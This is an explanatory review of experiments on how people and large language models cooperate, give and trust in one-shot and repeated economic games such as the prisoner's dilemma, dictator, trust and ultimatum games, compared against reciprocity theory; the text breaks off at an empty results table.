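# Do language models cooperate only when it pays? One-shot and repeated economic games

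## The games and what reciprocity theory predicts

In a social dilemma, each participant earns more by not cooperating, yet all earn more if all cooperate than if none do. The best known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested it in 1950 with two economists, who cooperated more than the theory predicted (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Experimenters have since run this game and similar ones with many thousands of people, mostly students playing for small sums of money.

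In the past few years, researchers have tested large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same games. They do so partly because companies are building agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, for jobs such as trading and buying. These agents will meet other agents whose interests differ from theirs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts failure to cooperate in such meetings among the main safety risks of systems with many agents.

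According to reciprocity theory, self-interested players cooperate only if a partner, a group or an onlooker can later reward or punish them. An experimenter can remove those conditions with a one-shot game, in which the players meet only once and leave no record for others to see. In a repeated game, they play the same game for several rounds and know each other's earlier moves. If the theory describes a player correctly, cooperation should disappear in one-shot games and can return in repeated ones. "Cooperate" and "defect" (the usual word for not cooperating) are names for moves here and imply nothing about motives.

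### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (the temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Two cooperators get R (the reward) each, and two defectors get P (the punishment) each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Tewolde and colleagues use the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting then earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is better whatever the partner does. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Experimenters usually also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

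The dictator game is simpler. One player receives a sum, say 10 points, and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no move. A self-interested dictator gives nothing. In the one-shot version, reciprocity can't explain a gift, because the recipient has done nothing for the dictator beforehand and can't reward or punish the dictator afterward. A gift must have some other cause, such as a concern for fairness or a habit.

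In the trust game, the first player receives a sum and may send some of it to the second. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, often by three, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends all of 10 dollars and the second returns half of the resulting 30, both finish with 15. But the second player earns most by keeping everything, and a first player who expects this sends nothing. Tewolde and colleagues use a simpler version in which each player chooses between two moves at the same time. If the first player invests and the second shares, each earns 10. If the first invests and the second keeps the money, the first earns 0 and the second 20. If the first holds back and the second chooses to keep, both earn 4. Keeping is better for the second player in every case, so a first player who expects it compares 0 from investing with 4 from holding back. Distrust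 takes one more step of reasoning than defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because investing is a mistake only if the partner will not share.

The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of n players holds an endowment e and puts some amount g into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays m units to every member, including those who contributed nothing, so a player's payoff is

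e − g + m × (the sum of all contributions).

The number m is the return to each player per unit contributed, and the dilemma exists when m lies between 1/n and 1. A player who contributes a unit loses a net 1 − m, but the group as a whole receives n × m, which is more than 1. In the three-player version in *CoopEval*, each player has one unit and m is 0.5. Each player earns 1.5 if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does. If only one player free rides, that player earns 2 and the two contributors earn 1 each. Embrey and colleagues point out that with two players and an all-or-nothing contribution, the public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma.

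### How a language model plays

To have a language model play a game, a researcher writes a text, called the prompt, with the rules, the payoffs and the moves of earlier rounds, and asks the model for a choice. Software then extracts the choice from the reply, computes the scores and builds the next prompt. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) did roughly this with six models. Its prompts included the game's context, the payoffs and the recent history, in wording close to that of the human experiments, and the models had to give both an action and an explanation.

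Other set-ups put far more into the prompt. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give each agent a self-interested goal, such as maximising its own long-term utility. They also give it a memory of its past encounters, a log of public messages about other players and, in some runs, a statement of what game theory predicts. Each agent reviews all this material in a reflection step before it acts again. Defection under those instructions is weaker evidence about the model's own tendencies than defection under a prompt that names no goal, because the model has done what its prompt asked.

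Even under the same rules, results from people and models are only loosely comparable. Human subjects learn during a session, so experimenters often discard the first few games. A model that starts each game from a fresh prompt has no such practice unless the researcher includes it in the prompt. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó paid his players a dollar for every 200 points, and they received $18.94 on average. A model's points have no monetary value and may not act as an incentive at all.

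### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

In 1971, the biologist Robert Trivers described reciprocal altruism, in which an individual gives something up to help another and expects a return later. When the same two individuals keep meeting, this is direct reciprocity, and each helps or harms the other according to how the other behaved. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the idea famous with computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which he described in a 1984 book. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, did particularly well in these tournaments.

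Such a scheme works only if further rounds are likely enough. The chance, after each round, that another follows is called the continuation probability, δ. The game is one-shot when δ = 0. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which gives two rounds at δ = 0.5 and four at δ = 0.75.

The calculation is easiest for a strategy harsher than tit-for-tat. Grim cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for as long as the game lasts. Suppose both players follow it. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in this round, R in the next round if there is one, and so on:

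R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns T once. From then on both players defect, and each remaining round brings P:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

The numerator is what a defector gains in the current round. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the defector's loss in each later round. A higher temptation payoff raises the threshold, and a lower punishment payoff reduces it.

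Dal Bó's first payoff table has T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10, so the threshold for δ is (100 − 65)/(100 − 35) = 35/65, or about 0.54. At δ = 0.5, a steady cooperator can expect 130 points and a defector 135, so retaliation is not quite enough to deter defection. At δ = 0.75, the figures are 260 and 205, so a defector can expect 55 points fewer than a cooperator.

No strategy can sustain steady mutual cooperation when δ is below 0.54. A player who always defects is sure of at least P per round, so permanent mutual defection is the worst punishment available. Players could still take turns cooperating while the other defects, and Dal Bó's calculations allow that pattern at δ = 0.5 under these payoffs, but it takes a good deal of coordination. Milder retaliation, such as tit-for-tat, requires a higher δ. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gains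 T − R now and loses R − S in the next round, so deterrence requires δ to be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 35/55, or about 0.64, with the same payoffs.

A δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible for self-interested players, but defection can still be a sensible choice. If the partner always defects, the best reply is to defect too, however long the game lasts. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium (a state in which neither player gains by changing course alone), and a player's decision depends on what they expect of the partner. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.75, Grim earns 55 points more than permanent defection against another Grim player, and 25 points less against a constant defector. Grim therefore earns more on average if the chance of meeting a Grim player is above 25/80, or about 31 percent. At the threshold of 0.54, the required chance is 100 percent.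 Low cooperation slightly above a threshold is therefore poor evidence against the theory, since a cautious player has good reason to defect there.

### A known last round

The argument so far assumes that the players never know that a round is the last. If they know in advance which round is last, a self-interested player defects in that round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both players can foresee this, so they also defect in the round before, since cooperating there cannot earn any later reward. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This is called backward induction, and it predicts defection in every round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length, however many rounds there are.

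That conclusion needs strong assumptions. Each player must be self-interested, able to follow the argument, and sure that the partner is both. David Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982 that when there is some chance that the partner is a genuine reciprocator, a self-interested player may do well to cooperate for most of the game and defect near the end. Early cooperation in a game of known length can therefore be strategic, but cooperation in the last round cannot be if nobody else will learn of it.

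### When strangers can see the record

Two people who will never meet again cannot retaliate against each other, but third parties can retaliate on their behalf. Indirect reciprocity means helping or refusing someone according to how they treated others. Researchers usually study it with the donation game. A donor chooses whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The players then change roles and partners.

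Zhu and colleagues analyse a version in which donors and recipients alternate, and the condition they reach can be checked in one line. Suppose everyone helps those with a clean record and refuses those who have ever defected. A donor who helps loses c now and can expect b in the next round, which happens with probability δ. A donor who refuses saves c and gets no more help. Helping pays when δb ≥ c, that is, when

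**δ ≥ c / b.**

If help costs 1 and is worth 2, the chance of a further round must be at least one half for direct reciprocity to sustain cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, T − R equals c and T − P equals b, so the threshold for direct retaliation is also c/b. Public information about a stranger can sustain cooperation as a shared past does between partners.

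For reciprocity to sustain cooperation, the record of past moves has to be visible and the players must be likely to play again. Zhu and colleagues prove that defection is the only equilibrium of their game when the last round is known, even if everybody sees every move. They state the same result for an endless game in which only the donor and the recipient see what happened. The second claim may be too strong for small groups. Dal Bó mentions a known exception, due to Michihiro Kandori, in which a player who suffers a defection starts defecting against others, and defection spreads until it reaches the player who started it. Dal Bó arranged the pairings in his own experiment so that players' choices could not come back to affect them in this way. Shuffling a few players between rounds is therefore not quite enough to create a series of one-shot games.

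The content of the record also matters. The simplest scoring rule counts every act of help as good and every refusal as bad. A player who refuses to help a known defector therefore loses reputation, even though the scheme depends on such punishment. More elaborate rules take into account whom the player refused. Tewolde and colleagues note that this information helps in theory to deal with players who help everybody and leave punishment to others, although human behaviour seems to fit the simpler rules better.

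### What people do

Dal Bó's experiment is the usual human benchmark for how the prospect of future rounds affects cooperation. He recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A four-sided die, rolled publicly after each round, determined whether the game continued. Cooperation averaged 9 percent in one-shot games, 27 percent when the chance of another round was δ = 0.5, and 38 percent when it was δ = 0.75. These averages exclude the first three games of each condition.

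Those three numbers pool two payoff tables. In the second, mutual cooperation earned 75 and mutual defection 45, while T and S stayed at 100 and 10, which lowers the threshold to 0.45. At δ = 0.5 mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium under the second table and not under the first. The rates for each table follow from the outcomes that Dal Bó reports:

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Threshold | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
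|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 65, 35, 10 | 0.54 | 13.4% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
| 100, 75, 45, 10 | 0.45 | 7.3% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Both, pooled | – | 9.2% | 27.4% | 37.6% |

The separate rows support the theory better than the pooled one. With the first table, a δ of 0.5 adds only about four percentage points to the one-shot rate, and the large rise comes between 0.5 and 0.75, where the threshold lies. With the second table, most of the rise has already happened by 0.5. The separate rows also matter for any comparison with models. Zheng and colleagues used only the first table but compared their models with the pooled human rates, so at δ = 0.5 they needed a human rate nearer 17 percent than 27.

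People needed practice to reach these results. Cooperation in one-shot games began at 26 percent and fell to 5 percent by the tenth game, while the two conditions with an uncertain future showed no such decline. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette gave each subject between 23 and 77 repeated games and found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience wherever the payoffs and δ ruled it out as an equilibrium. They conclude that cooperation must be a possible equilibrium for it to develop among experienced players. This condition isn't sufficient, and Embrey and colleagues report that the belief a player needs to risk cooperating, like the one worked out above for Grim, predicts behaviour better than the threshold alone.

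In games of known length, people follow backward induction only near the end. Dal Bó's subjects cooperated 35 percent of the time in the first of four rounds and 11 percent in the last. When the game had the same expected length but no fixed end, cooperation started at 46 percent and was still 35 percent in the fourth round, so the number of rounds alone does not explain it. Embrey and colleagues had subjects play up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. Averaged over all versions, first-round cooperation stayed at about 51 percent, while last-round cooperation fell from 8.0 percent in the first half of the session to 3.6 percent in the second. The gap was widest in the version most favourable to cooperation, which had eight rounds and a mild temptation to defect. In the second half of that session, subjects cooperated 88 percent of the time in the first round and 3 percent in the last. Subjects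 had learned to cooperate up to some point and then stop, and with experience they gradually stopped earlier.

Human cooperation rates in one-shot dilemmas vary with the game. Friederike Mengel's 2014 meta-study, as Embrey and colleagues describe it, compares people who change partners after every game with people who keep the same one. It attributes differences in cooperation mostly to the payoffs: how tempting it is to exploit a cooperator, and how much a cooperator risks. John Duffy and Jack Ochs saw 6 percent cooperation among subjects who changed partners every round, against 55 percent in repeated games with δ = 0.9. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal found a much smaller gap in a public goods game, 29 percent against 40 percent. A model that cooperates in a fifth of its one-shot games is therefore within the human range, while one that cooperates in nearly all of them is above it.

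The trust game has a larger record. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Standard theory predicts that nobody sends or returns anything in a single encounter, but people do both to a moderate degree, according to *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*. How much they send depends on the procedure, including whether the experimenter pays everyone or only a random few, and whether the counterpart is real or simulated. Johnson and Mislin's earlier version, *Cultures of Kindness*, covered 84 experiments and attributed about 40 percent of the variation in trust and 30 percent of the variation in trustworthiness to changes in the experimental procedure. A model's result therefore needs to be compared with results from people who played under the same rules.

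The standard summary of dictator games is Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study. Many people give something, although a purely self-interested player would give nothing. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, found the results robust with one important exception. Engel had reported no significant effect of letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it, but Zhang and Ortmann found a substantial one. How generous people appear therefore depends partly on the options the experimenter offers, and the same caution applies to language models.

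### Four accounts of the same move

Cooperation can arise in several ways, and researchers can rarely distinguish them from a single game. Strategic cooperation is chosen because it brings later rewards or avoids later punishments. Intrinsic reciprocity means returning kindness and punishing unkindness even when the player can gain nothing by it. Unconditional cooperation depends neither on the partner's past conduct nor on future consequences. A default is a choice, either to cooperate or to defect, that stays nearly the same when the incentives change; the term describes the behaviour without specifying its cause. These accounts predict different behaviour when the experimenter changes the conditions.

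| Condition | Strategic cooperation | Intrinsic reciprocity | Unconditional cooperation | Insensitive default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | Defects, gives nothing | Repays a kind move it has seen; otherwise acts on what it expects of the partner | Cooperates | Makes its usual choice |
| Longer horizon | Cooperates more, chiefly once δ passes the threshold | Changes only if it expects more kindness from the partner | No change | No change |
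| Known last round | Defects in that round, and often earlier | Keeps cooperating with a kind partner unless it expects defection | Cooperates | No change |
| Defecting partner | Retaliates where this protects later earnings | Retaliates even at a cost and with no future | Cooperates | No change |
| Visible record | Cooperates more when others can act on what they see | Being seen changes nothing; the partner's record may | No change | No change |

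Different kinds of player are predicted to behave the same way in several games, which limits what each experiment can establish. Defection in a one-shot game is consistent with both a strategic player and one that defects by default. Only a repeated game separates them, because the strategic player can start to cooperate there. Retaliation during a long game is consistent with both strategic cooperation and intrinsic reciprocity. A one-shot trust game separates these two, because the second player has no further earnings to protect, so any money it returns cannot be strategic.

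Strategic play predicts a drop in cooperation in the last round, but Embrey and colleagues point out that reciprocators would produce the same drop if they grew pessimistic about their partners as the end approached. To separate these explanations, Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length in which they knew, when choosing, whether the current round was the last. This let them compare the same person's choices with and without future rounds ahead. Embrey and colleagues cite this work, and a similar study by Luís Cabral and co-authors, as finding that human cooperation in such games is mainly strategic.

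Unconditional cooperation and a cooperative default predict the same behavior in every row of the table. An experimenter can distinguish them only by changing the payoffs, for instance by raising the cost of cooperating or reducing the partner's benefit. A player that cooperates for the partner's sake has a reason to stop once cooperation no longer benefits the partner, while a player that cooperates by default would continue.

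A player can also fit more than one column. In 1996, Russell Cooper and colleagues compared one-shot and ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with human subjects. Subjects cooperated more in the repeated games, but cooperation in the one-shot games was still clearly above zero. Altruism could not explain why they cooperated more when the game was repeated, and the cooperation in one-shot games could not come from concern for reputation.

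## Giving and cooperating in one-shot games

In 2023, Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker ran one of the first experiments on how language models play one-shot games. They had GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, play a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game. It cooperated in 65.4 percent of the dilemmas, compared with 37 percent in a meta-analysis of experiments with people. As dictator, it gave away more on average than people do and never kept the whole sum, which some people do. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024) report these results in a review, *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*.

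The comparison with people is rough. In the dilemma, the model was prompted to pretend to be a human, so its choices may reflect how its training text describes human players. Also, about 28 percent of the responses contained no clear answer. If the cooperation rate excludes these, the model clearly chose to cooperate in about 47 percent of all responses, still above the human figure.

Cooperation in a dilemma depends partly on what a player expects the partner to do, but giving in a dictator game does not. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) uses the dictator game for this reason, and collects 108 human experiments from 12 countries. In the 94 standard games, people gave away 30.6 percent on average, close to the 28 percent in Engel's meta-study. But few individuals gave close to the average. In the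 41 experiments with full distributions available, 34.7 percent of people gave nothing, 25.9 percent gave half and 8.5 percent gave everything. A model that always gives half therefore differs from people in both its average and its spread.

### Equal splits under many wordings

Early studies of models often used a single prompt, and small changes of wording can change a model's answer. To address this, *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) used ten neutral versions of the dictator's instructions, such as a request to decide how to distribute ten dollars "between you and a participant". Each version was run ten times, giving up to 100 answers per model for each setting. The study also varied the sum, the unit (several currencies, litres of water, kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that a developer places before the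 user's text. It tested eight variants of each while keeping the other two fixed.

The eight models tested were DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Most of them typically split the sum equally, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't, they usually gave more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen, by contrast, kept more for itself more often than the others did.

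DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split in every setting, while Gemini's gifts changed sharply with small changes in the instructions. Gemini was far more generous when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. It also tended to give a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

Short system prompts, such as one telling the model it is a helpful assistant, had little effect except on Mixtral. The long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's had a similar effect on Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's long prompt had no significant effect on any model. Einwiller and colleagues are not quite consistent about Llama, which they also list among the models that system prompts hardly affected.

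Each model extracted the amounts from its own free-form answer, with no second model to catch mistakes, and the analysis left out refusals and malformed replies. Extraction errors could make the figures less reliable for an erratic model like Gemini, but they are unlikely to explain why most of the eight models chose the same split.

The models in that study were mostly small or already dated in 2025, but a later experiment found much the same result with a neutral prompt. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B divide 100 units of money. With the neutral prompt, it gave away 46.4 percent on average. This rose only to 49.1 percent when the prompt described the decision-maker as generous, but fell to 22.1 percent when the prompt described a selfish one.

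### Giving with and without a threat of rejection

Another design tests whether a model gives more when the other player can retaliate. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the second player can't reject the split. People typically offer more in the ultimatum game, which suggests that part of their generosity there is strategic.

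Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison with ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They used the instructions from an ultimatum experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India, and changed them as little as possible to make a dictator game. The stakes ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times per condition and had to reply with only a number.

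DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave the recipient nothing in almost every dictator game. In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer, its most frequent offer was one rupee, though it often offered more. In its written reasoning, it worked out how little it could offer without risking a rejection. This behavior is close to what theory predicts for a self-interested player. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 also gave less in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game, as did GPT-3.5 Turbo except at the highest stake.

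The other five models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game. Neither self-interest nor concern for the recipient can explain this, because a rejected ultimatum offer leaves both players with nothing, which gives even a generous player an extra reason to offer more. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish the two games. Their dictator-game gifts are therefore weak evidence of generosity, since the models may not have taken into account that the recipient couldn't reject the split.

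### What an equal split can mean

Even a perfectly stable equal split has several possible explanations. A dictator who gives 5 out of 10 may care about the recipient, follow a norm of fairness, or pick the midpoint because it stands out, which economists call a focal point. A language model may also split equally because that is the most common answer to such questions in its training text. Einwiller and colleagues mention a related explanation, that models fall back on fairness as a safe answer.

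One way to separate some of these explanations is to change the price of giving. Suppose that a dictator has 10 units, gives x, and the experimenter multiplies the gift by m before passing it on. The dictator ends with 10 − x and the recipient with mx. These amounts are equal when

x = 10 / (1 + m).

A dictator who wants equal outcomes should therefore give less when each unit is worth more to the recipient. A dictator who wants the largest total should instead give everything when m is above 1. The table shows the predicted gifts for the standard game and for multipliers of 0.25 and 4, which Zhang and colleagues also used.

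| What determines the gift | m = 0.25 | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal final amounts | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Largest total payoff | 0 | any amount | 10 |
| A fixed habit of giving half | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) repeated Brookins and DeBacker's dictator game with a multiplier of this kind. They conclude that GPT-3.5's equal split was a focal point rather than an expression of fairness. Altruism explained the later GPT-4o's choices better than a dislike of inequality did. So two models can give similar amounts in the standard game for different reasons.

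Their results are stronger evidence against fairness in GPT-3.5 than against altruism. Economists often assume that each additional unit of money matters less to someone who already has more. If a dictator values both players' money equally in this way and maximises ln(10 − x) + ln(mx), the best gift is 5 at every value of m. This dictator cares about the recipient, but their gifts look the same as those of someone who gives 5 out of habit.

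Changing the recipient's starting wealth would distinguish the altruist from the habitual dictator. If the recipient already has r units, the altruist's best gift becomes (10 − r/m)/2. With r = 4 and no multiplier (m = 1), that is 3 units, while the habitual dictator still gives 5. A dictator who wants equal final amounts would also give 3 in this case, so an experiment has to vary both the multiplier and the recipient's starting wealth.

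In a bargaining game in *ChatGPT's financial discrimination between rich and poor* (2024), ChatGPT's offers favoured rich receivers, whereas people's favoured poor ones. This is hard to reconcile with a concern for need, but it could be strategic if receivers can refuse, because a rich receiver loses less by rejecting a low offer. A dictator game with the same variation in wealth would rule out that explanation, since its receivers cannot refuse.

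Another method has the dictator choose between two fixed allocations instead of dividing a sum, so the dictator can't default to giving half. For example, one option might give each player 400 and the other 400 to the dictator and 750 to the recipient. A dictator who dislikes inequality takes the first, and one who wants a larger total takes the second. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin used such choices with people in 2002. Filippas, Horton and Manning (2023) gave them to several models, 100 times each, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger total, and Llama 3 70B appeared more selfish. The GPT-4o result fits what Dodivers and Rafaï found with a different method.

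In the same experiment, the models gave different answers from one another, even though Filippas and colleagues think the original study was almost certainly in the training data of every model they used. Training on the published result evidently does not determine what a model will choose. The equal split also does not seem to come from a model's general picture of people. When Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how people would play, it put average giving at 42.4 percent, well above the true figure. But it predicted that only 15.7 percent of people would give exactly half, so a model that imitated such a population would give half fairly rarely.

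Later training may contribute instead. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) compared models of different sizes on written scenarios based on the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. Among the GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger ones chose more cooperative actions. Size made little difference in the other models. This fits the idea that training a model to be a helpful assistant also makes it share, although the study did not isolate which part of the training was responsible.

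Most of these explanations, including a norm of equality and a focal midpoint, don't account for dictators who give away more than half the money, as Grok, Gemini and Llama often did. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a 2026 study of the ultimatum game, also found that some models proposed more than half for the other player. Concern for the recipient would explain such gifts, as would a habit of serving whoever they are dealing with. The models may also have no self-interest, a possibility Einwiller and colleagues mention, in which case they would lose nothing they value by giving money away.

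### Returning money in the trust game

In a one-shot trust game, the second player has no strategic reason to return money. Players who return it may be motivated by intrinsic reciprocity, or by altruism, in which case they would have shared the money anyway. In 2004 the economist James Cox published a design that separates these two motives by adding matching dictator games.

Suppose the first player in a trust game has 10 units and sends 4, which the experimenter triples. The first player now has 6 and the second has 12. In the matching dictator game, the experimenter gives another pair 6 and 12 units, and the player with 12 decides how much to hand over without having been shown any trust. If second players return 5 units on average in the trust game and dictators with the same amounts give 3, then 3 of the 5 units are ordinary giving and the other 2 are reciprocity.

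Cox applied the same idea to the first player. Money sent in a trust game may be a gift or an investment, and a dictator game in which the recipient can't return anything measures the gift. Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models both versions in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, with 10 dollars to divide and transfers tripled in each. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which simulated people sent notably more when the other player could send something back, as one would expect if they were partly investing.

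Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. It gave away 46.4 percent as a dictator but invested only 16.4 percent in the trust game, where the multiplier made each transfer worth more to the other player. The multiplier could explain part of the gap, because if transfers triple, a player who wants equal outcomes and expects nothing back sends just 25 percent. The model sent even less, although it could get some of the money back.

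These comparisons all concern the first player, so they don't show whether a model returns money because someone trusted it. Only the matching game for second players can test that. Ordinary trust games show how much second players return. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT-4 returned 51 percent of what it could, compared with 34 percent for people, while Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude returned between 17 and 21 percent. The study included one-shot and repeated games, and only returns in the one-shot games rule out a strategic motive. Even in those games, a model that returns half may be giving what it would give as a dictator, when no one has trusted it.

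The amounts that first players send raise the same doubt. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly sent nothing, everything or a simple fraction such as a half or a fifth. People typically send about half of their money and like round numbers too, but a model that jumps between a few simple fractions may barely be weighing the payoffs. Trust also differs between generations of models. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models.

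*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Yan Leng and Yuan Yuan (2023) observed reciprocity and social learning in dictator games with several rounds. Because the games were repeated, this result does not establish that models repay kindness when they have nothing to gain.

### Generous early results and later defection

Early results suggested that models are more generous than people when nobody can reward or punish them. Some tests from 2026 suggest the opposite. Recent models defected in nearly all of the one-shot dilemmas in *CoopEval*, and DeepSeek-R1 kept almost everything in the dictator game.

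The date of a test doesn't explain the conflict, because other 2026 results still show a great deal of cooperation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and models in dilemmas with fixed and with shuffled partners. Shuffling makes the game more like a series of one-shot encounters. Human cooperation fell from 56.1 to 28.5 percent when partners were shuffled, but Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. With shuffled partners, most models were far more cooperative than people.

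The choice of models explains part of the difference between studies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with an identical prompt. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 percent of its choices and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5 percent. These were not one-shot games, but they show how much models can differ under the same instructions. A study of only three models can therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which end of this range they come from.

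Reasoning may explain some of the difference between models. DeepSeek-V3 split the money equally in the experiments by Einwiller and colleagues, while DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, gave recipients almost nothing in those by Polachek and colleagues. But the two models played under different prompts, so this comparison can't establish that reasoning caused the difference. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning models choose the option with the highest expected gain when the prompt sets no goal, though much of their evidence comes from lotteries, where nobody else's money is at stake.

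The studies also differ in their instructions. Brookins and DeBacker asked GPT-3.5 to pretend to be human in the dilemma. Polachek and colleagues tested a similar sentence in the ultimatum game and found that it raised the offers of most models, but not those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That makes it a less likely cause of the high cooperation in 2023, though the games were different. Instructions to be selfish have a clearer effect. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2023) found that they led GPT models to offer nothing in the dictator game.

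GPT-3.5 also provides the best evidence that wording and stakes matter. With Brookins and DeBacker's instructions and 10 euros to divide, it tended to give half. With Polachek and colleagues' instructions and 200,000 rupees, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 15.9 percent on average. Andersen's team had chosen the original wording of the second set of instructions to draw low offers from people, and it may do the same with models. The stakes and perhaps the exact version of the model also changed, so we don't know which difference caused the drop. Because the drop is so large, we can learn little about how models have changed by comparing an old model under one prompt with a new model under another.

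Finally, some of the conflict may come from comparing different games. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 in *CoopEval*, a player who dislikes inequality has a reason to defect if it expects the other player to defect, because both then get 1. If it cooperated, it would get 0 and the other player would get 3. The same player would split the money equally in a dictator game. So a model with the same values in both games could give half in one and defect in the other.

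It is doubtful that models are consistent in that way. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests, including ones about sharing, and tried to use them to predict the same models' choices in three social dilemmas. The predictions were not consistently accurate. Estimates from one dilemma did help to predict choices in the others, so the models were not choosing at random. But a generous answer in a simple allocation task did not reliably predict what a model did when other players' choices affected the outcome.

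## Whether the prospect of further rounds raises cooperation

If cooperation is strategic, it should rise mainly when δ, the chance of another round, passes the threshold. A simple experiment compares a one-shot game with a repeated one, but a player could pass this test by cooperating whenever a prompt mentions further rounds, without weighing the odds. A more demanding experiment moves δ from below the threshold to above it.

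### Dal Bó's experiment with six models

Zheng and colleagues came closest to repeating the standard human experiment. They used the first of Dal Bó's two payoff tables and his three values of δ (0, 0.5 and 0.75), so the threshold of 0.54 lies between the last two. In some sessions, a die roll decided whether each match continued. In others, matches had a known length of one, two or four rounds, the expected lengths under the three values of δ. The prompt cast each model as an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, who would earn a dollar for every 200 points. Four copies of each model took part in every session, and each copy met a new partner in every match.

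The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Condition | People | All six models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
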